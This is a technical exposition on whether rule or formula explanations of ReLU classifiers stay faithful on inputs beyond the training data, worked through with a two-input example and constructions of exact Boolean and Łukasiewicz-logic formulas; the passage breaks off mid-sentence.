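# Faithfulness of logic-based explanations of ReLU classifiers beyond the training data

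## Partition cells, formulas and what it means for them to agree

A ReLU classifier is a neural network that assigns inputs to classes, for example banknotes to "authentic" and "forged". Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, z, and outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise. This function, max(0, z), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A final layer combines the hidden units' outputs into a single score, and the classifier assigns the class "yes" if the score exceeds a threshold and "no" otherwise. A network with a few dozen units can have hundreds of weights, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about which inputs get a yes.

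Researchers have therefore tried for decades to restate such networks as rules. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, dates the effort to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant built expert systems around a neural network and extracted if-then rules from it to explain its inferences. Some later algorithms derive rules from each hidden unit and then combine them. Others treat the trained network as opaque and look for rules that map its inputs to its outputs. Either way, someone who reads a rule such as "yes if age exceeds 50 and blood pressure exceeds 140" expects it to predict the network's decision for the next patient. That expectation is justified only if the rule and the network agree on inputs outside the training data.

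### How hidden units divide the input space

A hidden unit is active when the value it receives is positive, and inactive otherwise. If a unit receives x1 − 0.5, for example, the line x1 = 0.5 separates the inputs that activate it from those that do not. With more than two input variables, this border is a hyperplane, the flat equivalent of a line in higher dimensions. Each unit in a layer has its own border. An input's activation pattern lists which hidden units are active for it, and a partition cell is the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern.

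Inside a cell the network is linear. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2025) shows this for a network with one hidden layer, which computes W2·relu(W1·x + b1) + b2, where the W's are tables of weights and the b's are constants. For a given input, applying ReLU is the same as multiplying each hidden unit's value by 1 if the unit is active and by 0 if it is not. If z is the list of these ones and zeros, the output is W2·diag(z)·(W1·x + b1) + b2. As long as z stays fixed, this is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The conditions that fix z are linear inequalities, so each cell is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The same holds for deeper networks if z includes the units of every hidden layer.

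A network small enough to work out by hand will serve for the rest of the argument. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and it gives yes when

ReLU(x1 − 0.5) + ReLU(x2 − 0.5) > 0.125.

The two units divide the unit square into four squares of area 0.25. Schmitt (2024), in *Logic interpretations of ANN partition cells*, labels such cells 00, 01, 10 and 11, with a 1 for each active unit. The score is zero in cell 00, x1 − 0.5 in cell 10, x2 − 0.5 in cell 01, and x1 + x2 − 1 in cell 11.

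Real networks have many more cells. A network with l hidden units has at most 2^l activation patterns, though geometry usually rules out most of them. Pan and Srikumar (2015), in *Expressiveness of Rectifier Networks*, cite the standard result that n hyperplanes in general position cut a d-dimensional space into C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,s) is the number of ways to choose s things out of n. Two lines in a plane give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions. Twenty units on five inputs give 21,700, compared with more than a million conceivable patterns. Schmitt (2026), in *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks*, points out that some regions may lie wholly outside the permitted range of the inputs, where no input reaches them. Even if all 21,700 were within range, a thousand training examples could fall in at most a thousand of them, fewer than one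 in twenty. A cell is called occupied if it contains at least one training example.

### Atoms and formulas

An atom is a true-or-false test on the input, such as "age exceeds 50". A *Boolean* formula joins atoms with "and", "or" and "not", and is itself either true or false for each input.

The choice of atoms largely determines what a formula can express. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) uses the network's own borders as atoms, so each atom places the input on one side of a hyperplane. These atoms can specify the cell exactly, but a person can understand them only if the weighted sum behind each one is meaningful. Tests on single attributes are easier to read, but their borders normally cut across the cells. In the example, A is "x1 exceeds 0.5" and B is "x2 exceeds 0.5". These tests avoid the problem because A is true exactly when the x1 unit is active, and B exactly when the x2 unit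 is.

A formula can reproduce a network's decisions without following its internal divisions. *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network* (2021) reports a simulation in which a network learned, with 100% accuracy, a label defined by the formula "(v1 and v3) or (v2 and not v3)", which uses three of the ten 0/1 attributes. The formula has two terms, one for each value of v3, but the network's activation patterns sorted the inputs into three clusters. Other methods start from the cells. Schmitt's, for example, converts the weights of each cell into logical expressions. In both cases, whether the formula gives the right decisions is a separate question from whether it resembles the network's internal structure.

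Suppose the small network's training data consist of four points. The points (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4) have the label no, the points (0.9, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.9) have the label yes, and the network classifies all four correctly. A formula over A and B amounts to a truth table with four rows, one for each combination of true and false. Each row corresponds to a minterm, a conjunction that contains every attribute once, either plain or negated, such as "A and not B". The two no points fall in the row where A and B are both false, and the two yes points fall in the row where both are true. No training point falls in the rows for "A and not B" and "B and not A", so the training data don't determine the formula's value there.

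In *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) study learning from partial truth tables of this kind. They call the blank rows "don't-care" rows, a term from circuit design, and call any formula that matches the filled rows a completion, regardless of its values in the blank ones. Two blank rows allow four completions: "A and B", "A" alone, "B" alone, and "A or B". With ten atoms there are 1,024 rows, so a data set that fills 500 of them leaves 2^524 completions. Logic minimisers such as Espresso, which Ghoukasian and Kratsios build on, use the blank rows to shorten the formula. Brevity is desirable in an explanation, but it doesn't indicate what the network does in those rows.

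### Fidelity, cell by cell

Write N(x) for the network's decision on input x and F(x) for the formula's. Let μ be a probability distribution over inputs, that is, a statement of which inputs turn up and how often. The fidelity of F under μ is the probability that the two decisions coincide:

fidelity(F) = Pr[F(x) = N(x)], with x drawn from μ.

This is now the usual measure. The systematic review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists 34 references for comparing a simple model's outputs with those of the black box it imitates. The choice of μ varies between papers and is often left implicit. We first take μ to be uniform over the unit square, so probability equals area.

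In cell 00 the score is zero, so the network outputs "no" everywhere. In cell 10 the score is x1 − 0.5, which passes the threshold when x1 exceeds 0.625, or on three quarters of the cell. The same holds in cell 01 with x2 in place of x1. In cell 11 the network outputs "no" only where x1 + x2 is at most 1.125. This region is a triangle with two sides of length 0.125 and an area of about 0.0078, or 3.1% of the cell, and the network outputs "yes" on the other 96.9%. The formulas "A and B" and "A or B" are constant within each cell, so we can compare them with the network by adding up the areas where they agree.

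| Cell | Share of the cell where the network gives yes | Area where "A and B" matches the network | Area where "A or B" matches the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 10 | 75% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 01 | 75% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 11 | 96.9% | 0.2422 | 0.2422 |
| Whole square | 61.7% | 0.6172 | 0.8672 |

So "A and B" has a fidelity of 61.7% and "A or B" has a fidelity of 86.7%, although neither makes an error on the training data. The two formulas give the same output in every cell that contains training points, so the entire difference comes from cells 10 and 01, which contain none.

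The network gives yes on 61.7% of the square, so a "formula" that always gave yes would match it on exactly as much of the square as "A and B" does. *Unifying VXAI* describes reporting separate figures for each class in data sets where one class is much more common than the other. Calculated this way, "A and B" matches the network on 98.0% of the area where the network gives no, but on only 39.2% of the area where it gives yes.

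The formula "A or B" also disagrees with the network at some points, and no other formula over A and B can do better. Any such formula gives a single decision for each whole cell, and "A or B" already gives the network's majority decision in all four cells, so the maximum fidelity is 86.7%. A formula over other atoms, "x1 exceeds 0.625, or x2 exceeds 0.625, or x1 + x2 exceeds 1.125", gives the network's decision at every point of the square. Low fidelity can therefore mean that someone filled in the blank rows wrongly or that the atoms were too coarse.

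### Accuracy, soundness and coverage

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a classifier or a formula gives the true label, so a formula's accuracy is measured without reference to the network. Zhou defined fidelity and accuracy over a test set and showed with a single example that they can conflict. If the network misclassifies a new test example, rules that repeat the error gain fidelity but lose accuracy, while rules that give the true label gain accuracy but lose fidelity. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and resolved it by choosing the measure according to the purpose of the rules. If the goal is an accurate, readable classifier and the network is only a means of getting one, the evaluation should leave out fidelity. If the goal is to understand the trained network, the evaluation should leave out accuracy, since rules more accurate than the network misdescribe it and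 are therefore undesirable.

In the small network, ranking explanations by accuracy can favor the less faithful one. Suppose the true label is yes exactly when both inputs exceed 0.5, which is consistent with all four training labels. Over the whole square, "A and B" is then 100% accurate and "A or B" is 50% accurate, but "A or B" has higher fidelity to the network.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found the same separation on real data. Eshbaugh trained linear models to imitate ReLU networks that predict a number instead of a class, and measured fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the imitation reproduces. On medical insurance costs, the imitation scored 0.92 against the network. Against the true costs it scored only 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on those costs and 0.87 for the network. An R² is not a share of matching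 decisions, so these numbers do not transfer to classifiers, but they show that a close imitation can miss what made the network a better predictor.

Fidelity and accuracy apply to a formula that gives a decision for every input. Many explanations instead consist of separate rules, each with a condition and a class. A rule is sound if the network gives its class wherever its condition holds. For the small network, the rule "if neither A nor B, then no" is sound, but "if A and B, then yes" is unsound because at (0.55, 0.55) both atoms are true, the score is 0.1, and the network gives no.

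Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) use a graded version of this property in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. The precision of a rule is the probability that the network gives the rule's class to an input drawn from μ, given that the input meets the rule's condition. The rule "if A and B, then yes" has a precision of 96.9% under the uniform distribution and 100% on the training data. A sound rule has a precision of 100% under every distribution that gives its condition nonzero probability, but an unsound rule can also reach 100% under a distribution that gives its exceptions zero probability.

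A sound rule can also be nearly useless if its condition almost never holds. Coverage is the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, for which an explanation yields a decision. For example, the rules "if neither A nor B, then no" and "if x1 exceeds 0.625, then yes" are both sound, and together they cover all four training points but only 62.5% of the square. The pair's fidelity over the whole square depends on how the uncovered 37.5% is scored, though the covered share sets bounds on it. Coverage also matters when reading published fidelity figures, because authors may report a single rule's precision as its fidelity, as *Unifying VXAI* notes. A figure of 96.9% for "if A and B, then yes" would then be correct but would describe only a quarter of the inputs.

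### Which inputs count

Fidelity, precision and coverage depend on how often different inputs occur, but soundness does not. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials. This might be reasonable in North America but would not be in Australia. The recogniser and its explanations stay the same, and only μ changes. They conclude that users may have to reassess faithfulness in each setting where they apply the system.

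For the small network the effect of μ is easy to compute:

| Distribution μ | Fidelity of "A and B" | Fidelity of "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| The four training points | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform over the two occupied cells | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| The four 0/1 inputs, equally likely | 50% | 100% |
| Uniform over the whole square | 61.7% | 86.7% |

The 0/1 inputs are the corners of the square, and they are the natural choice when every attribute is a yes-or-no fact. Ghoukasian and Kratsios measure error uniformly over them in their main results, with an extension to other distributions. But a formula can match the network at every corner and still disagree with it inside the square. "A or B" does so on 13.3% of the square, for example at (0.55, 0.2), where one input is only slightly above its cut-off. These errors are harmless if the attributes are binary, because such inputs never occur, but they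 matter if the attributes are measurements rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The distribution used to measure fidelity can range continuously from the whole space to a single input. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) uses a family of distributions with one parameter, σ, in which each attribute independently keeps its value from a reference input with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)). The distribution is uniform over all inputs at σ = 0 and concentrates on the reference input as σ grows. On the corners of the square, with (1, 1) as the reference input, the fidelity of "A and B" is 50% at σ = 0, 79% at σ = 2 and 96% at σ = 4. A sufficiently local test will make almost any formula look faithful if the formula is correct at the reference input.

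The fidelity of a formula is the sum, over the cells, of each cell's probability times the rate of agreement inside it. A cell's probability is the integral of the input density over the cell, and Chaudhari and Moura derive a computable expression for it when the inputs follow a mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions). A change of distribution moves probability between cells, and it can also change the rate of agreement inside a cell by moving probability within it. Eshbaugh's experiment on California house prices shows how large the combined effect can be. He trained on districts in the middle 80% of the income range, where the linear imitation's R² against the network was about 0.65. R² fell to 0.289 in the bottom tenth by income but stayed at about 0.65 in the top tenth.

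Most people who use an explanation care about new data from the same source as the training data, but this is the distribution they know least about, because they have only a sample of it. An experiment by Chaudhari and Moura gives some idea of the difficulty. They took a handwritten-digit classifier with three hidden layers of 16 units, fitted a Gaussian to the training images of each digit, and used it to list the most probable activation patterns. They then counted how many test images had a pattern on the list. At the most generous setting, the share ranged from 63% to 100%, depending on the digit. Part of the shortfall must come from the Gaussian, which is a crude model of handwriting, so the experiment does not measure how often a new image lands in an unoccupied cell. But it does suggest that one should not assume a short list of cells is complete without checking.

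In the small example, the training points suggest a source in which x1 and x2 rise and fall together. Suppose 2% of its inputs fall in cells 10 and 01, the rest divide equally between cells 00 and 11, and inputs are spread evenly within each cell. Then "A and B" has a fidelity of 97.0% and "A or B" has 98.0%. A test on 100 fresh inputs has a 13% chance of including none from cells 10 and 01, in which case the two formulas score the same again. If the test does include one, it may well be an input like (0.55, 0.2), where the network's answer is no, which favours "A and B" even though its fidelity is lower. Both formulas passed every check that the four training points allowed, so it remains to ask what other evidence could distinguish them.

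## Formulas that equal the network by construction

The four training points are not enough to distinguish "A and B" from "A or B", but the network's weights are. Anyone who has the weights can rewrite the network as a formula one step at a time. If every step preserves the output, the formula agrees with the network wherever the steps are valid. This proof does not use the training data, so it covers unoccupied cells as fully as occupied ones. Several such constructions exist, and they differ in the inputs for which the proof holds and in the atoms they use. Both differences affect how useful the result is to a reader.

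### Disjunctions of hyperplane tests

Take a network with one hidden layer in which every output weight is 1. ReLU(u) is the larger of 0 and u, so the sum of two units is the largest of the four numbers obtained by including or leaving out each of u and v:

ReLU(u) + ReLU(v) = max(0, u, v, u + v).

A maximum exceeds a threshold exactly when at least one of its members does. In the two-input example, u is x1 − 0.5, v is x2 − 0.5 and the threshold is 0.125. Zero never exceeds 0.125, so the other three members, u, v and u + v, give the exact formula quoted earlier, "x1 exceeds 0.625, or x2 exceeds 0.625, or x1 + x2 exceeds 1.125".

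Pan and Srikumar proved the general version. Since 3·ReLU(z) equals ReLU(3z), the size of each output weight can move inside its hidden unit, leaving only output weights of 1 and −1. The units with weight 1 contribute a maximum over all their subsets, as above. A unit with weight −1 contributes −ReLU(z), which is the smaller of 0 and −z. A minimum exceeds a threshold only when all its members do, so these units add conjunctions. If the example's second unit had weight −1, the network would give yes when ReLU(x1 − 0.5) − ReLU(x2 − 0.5) exceeds 0.125, and the exact formula would be "x1 exceeds 0.625 and x1 − x2 exceeds 0.125".

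In general, the network outputs yes when some subset of the positive units passes the threshold whichever subset of the negative units is counted against it. This condition is an "or" of "and"s, called disjunctive normal form (DNF). Each atom adds up the values that a chosen set of units receives, so it compares a weighted sum of the attributes with a constant. The theorem holds for every real-valued input.

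With p positive and q negative units there are 2^(p+q) such tests. If all n units are positive, the empty subset yields a constant and 2^n − 1 tests remain. Pan and Srikumar proved that some networks with at least as many inputs as hidden units need all of them. The example shows why when it is extended from two inputs to twenty, with a unit ReLU(xi − 0.5) for each input and the same threshold. The border between no and yes then has 1,048,575 flat faces, one for each non-empty set of inputs, and a formula built from hyperplane tests needs a separate test for each face. If inputs are restricted to 0 and 1, the number of threshold units need only grow with the square of the network's size, according to a theorem by Martens and colleagues that Pan and Srikumar cite.

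Having few inputs also reduces the number of tests. At any point, the subset that attains the maximum is the set of units active there, so when all output weights are positive, one can drop every subset that is not the activation pattern of some cell. For twenty units on five inputs, at most 21,700 tests remain.

Dropping the subsets that belong to unoccupied cells, which the training data never reached, makes the formula inexact. In the two-input example, only "x1 + x2 exceeds 1.125", from cell 11, would remain. It is sound as a rule for yes, but it misses inputs such as (0.9, 0.1), and as a complete formula it has a fidelity of only 76.6% over the square.

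It also matters that the tests come from the weights, because training on labelled examples can fail to find an exact formula even when one exists. Pan and Srikumar labelled 10,000 random points with randomly constructed ReLU networks of three or ten hidden units, then trained networks of near-threshold units on most of those points. With 2^n units, the learners were large enough to represent the exact formula. Yet when the source network had three hidden units, the learners' errors stayed large on both the training and test points, so overfitting was not the cause.

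### Deeper networks

Pan and Srikumar left networks with several hidden layers as an open problem. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* covers them by describing the cells one at a time. These networks are harder to describe because a second-layer unit has no single border. Suppose a second-layer unit in the example is active when the score exceeds 0.125. Its border is the line x1 = 0.625 in cell 10, the line x2 = 0.625 in cell 01 and the line x1 + x2 = 1.125 in cell 11. It has no border in cell 00.

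The construction treats each of these half-spaces as a separate atom, which turns the network into a theory in ordinary propositional logic or, equivalently, a decision tree. Each path in the tree fixes an activation pattern, and each leaf holds the linear function for that cell. The tree gives the same output as the network on every real-valued input. The paper describes finding and storing all the cells as a challenge.

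*Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (2023) uses the same decomposition to convert a deep network into one with three layers. The first layer computes all the linear functions and half-space tests, and the last uses the tests to select the linear function that applies. The theorem allows some weights to be infinite. A network of any depth can therefore be described exactly, but the description needs a part for every cell.

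### Formulas whose truth values are numbers

Another approach keeps the attributes themselves as atoms and changes the logic. In Łukasiewicz logic a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1, and the connectives are arithmetic operations:

- not: ¬x = 1 − x
- or: x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)
- and: x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1)

If x and y are 0 or 1, these are the ordinary "not", "or" and "and". Between 0 and 1 they behave differently, and repeating a term can change the result. If x is 0.3, then x ⊕ x is 0.6.

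McNaughton's theorem states which functions such formulas can express. A function that takes inputs between 0 and 1 to outputs between 0 and 1 is the truth function of some formula exactly when it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces with integer coefficients. A ReLU network with integer weights computes a function of this kind, provided its output stays between 0 and 1. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm that reads the formula off the network, for any number of inputs and layers. It works as follows on a network with one input,

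g(x) = ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(2x − 1),

whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1.

1. Replace each ReLU by clipped units σ(z) = min(1, max(0, z)). Since 2x is never more than 2, ReLU(2x) equals σ(2x) + σ(2x − 1), while ReLU(2x − 1) equals σ(2x − 1). The network becomes σ(2x) − σ(2x − 1).
2. Find a formula for each clipped unit by reducing its weights one unit at a time, with the identity σ(f) = (σ(f − x) ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(f − x + 1). For f = 2x this gives (x ⊕ x) ⊙ 1, or simply x ⊕ x. For f = 2x − 1 it gives (0 ⊕ x) ⊙ x, or x ⊙ x. The output unit, which subtracts one value b from another value a, is a ⊙ ¬b.
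3. Substitute the formulas for the hidden units into the formula for the output unit. The result is (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x).

At x = 0.75, x ⊕ x is 1 and x ⊙ x is 0.5, so the formula equals 0.5, as does g. They agree for every x between 0 and 1. With the connectives read in their ordinary sense, the formula means "x or x, and not both x and x", which is a contradiction. That reading is correct at x = 0 and x = 1, where g is zero. But a classifier that gives yes when g exceeds 0.5 accepts everything between 0.25 and 0.75, while the ordinary reading suggests that it accepts nothing.

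For rational weights, Zhang and Bölcskei add division by whole numbers to the logic. They multiply a unit's weights by their common denominator, split the unit into several units with integer weights, and divide the results again. Applied to the two-input example, this gives a short formula for the score:

½(x1 ⊙ x1) ⊕ ½(x2 ⊙ x2).

The network outputs yes when the formula's truth value exceeds 0.125. The formula cannot include this cut-off, because truth functions in this logic are continuous and a yes-or-no decision jumps at the cut-off.

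Real weights require multiplication by constants between 0 and 1. For instance, the unit σ(x1/√2 − 2·x2) becomes (x1/√2) ⊙ ¬(x2 ⊕ x2). Training normally produces real weights, so the formula for a trained network contains many of the network's numerical weights.

The correspondence also restricts values to between 0 and 1, but attributes such as age and income usually fall outside that range. In 2026, Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen, in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, extended the correspondence to rational-weight networks whose inputs and outputs can be any real numbers. For each bound k, they rescale the range from −k to k to the range from 0 to 1. The formula then matches a rescaled version of the network, and a classifier's threshold must be rescaled in the same way.

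### How long the formulas become

Zhang and Bölcskei show that the formula for one clipped unit contains at most 2^m − 1 occurrences of variables, where m is the sum of the absolute values of its integer weights. This bound grows quickly when fractional weights have to be converted to integers. For example, the weights 0.137 and 0.862 have a common denominator of 1,000, so the method for rational weights splits a unit with these weights into 1,000 units with weights 137 and 862. The bound for each of those units is 2^999 − 1. The method for real weights can remove any weight up to 1 in a single step, and it needs only two rounds for the same original unit.

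The formula's length also depends on the network's architecture. Feeding g into itself s times gives a sawtooth function with 2^s linear pieces. A deep network that repeats g and a network with one hidden layer can both compute this function. From either network, the algorithm extracts a formula with perfect fidelity to both. The formula from the deep network has 4^s occurrences of x, or 256 for s = 4. The length of the formula from the one-hidden-layer network grows in proportion to 2^(2^(s+1)), which is about 4.3 billion at s = 4.

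Zhang and Bölcskei also generated random formulas with 4 to 14 occurrences of one variable, built deep networks from them, and ran the extraction algorithm on those networks. The extracted formulas were almost exactly as long as the originals, which is good evidence that the algorithm preserves logical structure when a network has it. But none of these networks was trained on data, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trained network has a short formula to recover.

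Two networks that compute the same function may yield formulas that look different. The main theorem of *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Neural Networks by Many-Valued Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) covers networks with integer weights that map inputs between 0 and 1 to outputs between 0 and 1. If two of these networks agree on every input, one can be turned into the other by a finite chain of rewrites, each of which applies an axiom of Łukasiewicz logic. The proof relies on Chang's completeness theorem, which guarantees such a chain between any two formulas with the same truth function.

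One of their examples is a network with two hidden layers whose formula is (¬x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (x ⊙ y). Regrouping puts ¬x next to x, and since ¬x ⊙ x is always 0, the whole formula reduces to 0. The network appears to depend on both inputs but outputs zero everywhere. Rewriting can thus simplify an explanation without losing fidelity. The theorem guarantees that a chain exists between two given formulas, but it does not identify the shortest equivalent formula. No single exact formula can be called the logic of the function, because others with a different structure match the network just as exactly.

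Exact formulas need not be exponentially long. *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks* (2026) revisits two earlier constructions in Łukasiewicz logic that can grow exponentially, and presents a new one for which both the computing time and the formula's size are polynomial. This does not conflict with Pan and Srikumar's lower bound, which applies to threshold tests. Łukasiewicz connectives can add. For the twenty-input version of the example, which needs 1,048,575 hyperplane tests, the formula

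(1/20)(x1 ⊙ x1) ⊕ … ⊕ (1/20)(x20 ⊙ x20)

contains only forty occurrences of variables, and the network gives yes when its value exceeds 0.0125. In words, it adds up how far each input exceeds 0.5 and compares the total with a cut-off, which is also how the network computes its decision. Here the restatement is easy to follow because all the weights are alike. With a few hundred unrelated weights, a compact formula of this kind would be about as hard to follow as the network itself.

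### A circuit first and a network second

The constructions so far start from an existing network. In work that appeared in September 2026, Ghoukasian and Kratsios instead start from a partial truth table. They learn a Boolean formula from its filled rows and then build a ReLU network that computes the formula.

The learning algorithm starts from the constant answer 0 and corrects it in stages. At each stage it marks the training rows that the current formula gets wrong. It then estimates each attribute's influence on these errors, which is how often changing that attribute alone turns an error into a correct answer or the reverse. The estimate uses pairs of training rows that differ only in that attribute. The algorithm keeps up to K of the most influential attributes and builds a smaller truth table over them. Each row of this table takes the majority value of the training rows that match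 it, and stays blank if there is a tie or no match. The logic minimiser Espresso turns the table into a short formula, and the algorithm combines this correction with the previous result by "exclusive or", which flips the answer wherever the correction is true.

Compilation replaces each connective with a few ReLU units. Let s be the sum of two 0/1 values. Then ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2) is 1 only when both values are 1, so it computes "and", while ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) is 1 when at least one value is 1, so it computes "or". The network has five layers after the input and agrees with the formula on all 2^B combinations of B yes-or-no attributes. Fidelity is therefore 100% under every distribution over those combinations, no matter how few of them were in the training data.

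The proof covers only 0/1 inputs. For inputs between 0 and 1, the "and" and "or" units compute ⊙ and ⊕, so the "or" unit outputs 0.75 at (0.55, 0.2). Ghoukasian and Kratsios assign no Boolean meaning to such values. They also warn that fine-tuning, in which further training adjusts the weights, might not preserve the equality. The formula then describes the network as it was before fine-tuning, and whether it matches the fine-tuned network is again an open question.

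Whether the learned formula gives the true label in the blank rows is a matter of accuracy, and for this the paper offers a statistical guarantee. With T training rows, at most m stages, and remaining errors that depend on at most S attributes at each stage, the share of the full truth table that the formula gets wrong is at most

C·√( m·(2^S + S·ln(eB/S) + ln(m/δ)) / T ).

Here C is a constant whose value the theorem leaves unspecified. The bound holds except with probability δ, plus the probability that the influence estimates fail. It also depends on several assumptions:

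- The training rows are independent and uniform draws from the full table.
- Each stage uses a fresh portion of the data.
- The influence estimates stay within a set tolerance of the true values at every stage.
- A clear margin separates the influences of the attributes that should be kept from the rest.
- The remaining errors depend only on the attributes that should be kept, and S is no larger than K.

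The algorithm in Ghoukasian and Kratsios's experiments reuses its data across stages, so the theorem does not cover it directly. A user also cannot confirm the margin, because the true influences depend on the blank rows.

The bound is loose at modest sample sizes. With 15 attributes, S = 8, a single stage, 1,000 rows and δ = 0.05, it is 0.52 even if C is 1, which is no better than guessing. In an experiment with 1,000 rows and a target that depended on 8 of 15 attributes, the formula was 99.3% accurate when K was also 8, compared with 72.7% for a ReLU network trained in the usual way. With 23 attributes and 4,000 rows, where few pairs of training rows differ in exactly one attribute, the formula's accuracy fell to 60.7%, below that of the conventionally trained network. In both experiments the compiled network matched its formula perfectly, including the formula's mistakes.

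### Exactness and readability

| Construction | Where equality holds | Atoms | What drives the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Srikumar | All real inputs, one hidden layer | Tests on weighted sums, one for each choice of units | Subsets of hidden units |
| *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* | All real inputs, any depth | Half-spaces, which vary with the cell in deeper layers | Number of cells |
| Zhang and Bölcskei | Inputs and outputs between 0 and 1 | Attributes with degrees of truth | Weights and architecture |
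| Ghoukasian and Kratsios | 0/1 inputs, before any fine-tuning | Yes-or-no attributes | Attributes per stage and number of stages |

An exact formula matches the network everywhere on its domain, so checking fidelity does not require choosing a distribution or collecting test inputs, and every rule that follows from the formula is sound. However, these proofs treat weights and activations as exact numbers, whereas computers round them, which could change the classification of inputs very close to a decision boundary. Heiman and colleagues point to separate logical characterisations of networks that compute with floating-point numbers.

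The larger problem is that a proof of agreement doesn't make a formula useful to a person. In a lending network, an atom might be "0.31 × income − 1.20 × debt + 0.08 × age exceeds 0.47". A reader can calculate whether this is true for a given applicant, but could hardly say what it means or guess whether it holds without calculating. Pan and Srikumar's atoms can be harder to interpret than the borders of individual units, because each may combine the sums of several units. Ghoukasian and Kratsios avoid weighted sums, but their experiments allowed up to twenty stages joined by "exclusive or". To predict a decision from twenty stages, a reader would have to evaluate them all and check whether an odd number are true.

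This suggests that a good explanation needs more than exactness. A large formula with obscure atoms may be acceptable if another program will use it to analyse the network. But for a doctor or loan officer who needs to anticipate the network's decisions, a slightly wrong formula over familiar attributes can be more useful than an exact one they cannot follow.

In the two-input example, dropping the only test that combines both attributes simplifies the formula to "x1 exceeds 0.625, or x2 exceeds 0.625" with little loss of fidelity. The simpler formula is wrong only in a small triangle where neither input exceeds 0.625 but their sum exceeds 1.125, so its fidelity over the square is 99.2%. Adding "or both exceed 0.5625" halves the error. No finite set of single-attribute tests removes the error entirely, because such tests can only approximate a slanted border with a staircase.

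These figures were easy to obtain because the example has only four cells. For a larger network, the proof that the exact formula equals the network no longer applies once the formula is shortened, and checking the shortened formula against the network is a hard computation. Comparing the two on the training data takes far less computation, but "A and B" passes that test as easily as the shortened formula does.

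## Formulas tested on the training data

Schmitt's method (2024, extended in 2026) falls between an exact construction and a test on data. Schmitt derives the formula from the network's weights, but rounds those weights, keeps only some of the cells, and then uses the training data to check that the result still classifies well. The rounding has a guarantee that also holds for inputs outside the training data, but the choice of cells and the check on the data do not.

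### Minterm values as inputs

The method is for networks with a single layer of ReLU units, and for data with a few attributes that a person can interpret. An increasing function first rescales each attribute to run from 0 to 1, and the result counts as the degree to which the input has a property such as "high variance". The network does not receive these degrees directly. Its inputs are the values of all the minterms, where "and" means multiplication and "not" means subtraction from 1. Two attributes give four inputs:

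- neither: (1 − x1)·(1 − x2)
- x2 only: (1 − x1)·x2
- x1 only: x1·(1 − x2)
- both: x1·x2

At (0.8, 0.1) these values are 0.18, 0.02, 0.72 and 0.08. Minterm values are never negative and always sum to 1, because they equal the probabilities of the four outcomes when x1 and x2 are the probabilities of two independent events. Four attributes require 16 network inputs and 20 attributes would require more than a million, so Schmitt limits the method to small tables.

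The value of a longer expression is the sum of the values of the minterms that make it true. At (0.8, 0.1), for example, "x1 or x2" has the value 0.02 + 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.82. Unlike in Łukasiewicz logic, repeating a term doesn't change the value, because the same minterms make "x1 and x1" and "x1" true.

Within a cell, the score is a weighted sum of the minterm values. At each corner of the square, one minterm value is 1 and the others are 0, so each weight is the score the cell's linear function gives at one corner. The earlier two-input example takes attributes instead of minterm values, but is easy to convert. Its first unit receives x1 − 0.5, which is −0.5 at the two corners where x1 is 0 and 0.5 at the two where x1 is 1. The weights for the example's three active cells are as follows.

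| Cell | Neither | x2 only | x1 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 01 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the sum of the two above it because a unit adds the same linear function to the score in every cell where it is active, and nothing elsewhere. A cell's map (its list of weights) is therefore the sum of the maps of its active units. With five hidden units and four attributes, 5 × 16 = 80 weights are enough to work out the maps of all 32 activation patterns.

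This makes an unoccupied cell as easy to write out as an occupied one, so Schmitt does not leave such cells out to save effort. The 2026 paper treats a cell as unimportant if it contains no training examples, or examples of only one class, because such a cell plays no part in separating the classes. That is reasonable for explaining how the network separates its training data, but not for explaining how it will classify a new input.

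### From weights to logic expressions

The 2026 paper illustrates the next step with a cell whose four weights are −8, 3, 6 and 2. The network outputs yes when the score exceeds 2. Schmitt rescales the weights so that two binary digits can represent them, drops the fractional parts, and writes the whole numbers in binary.

| Minterm | Weight | Rescaled | Whole number | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
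| Neither | −8 | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| x2 only | 3 | 3.14 | 3 | 11 |
| x1 only | 6 | 3.99 | 3 | 11 |
| Both | 2 | 2.85 | 2 | 10 |

Each column of binary digits selects a set of minterms, and any set of minterms is a logic expression. The left digit, which is worth 2, is 1 for every minterm except "neither", so it gives "x1 or x2". The right digit, worth 1, gives "exactly one of x1 and x2". The new score is

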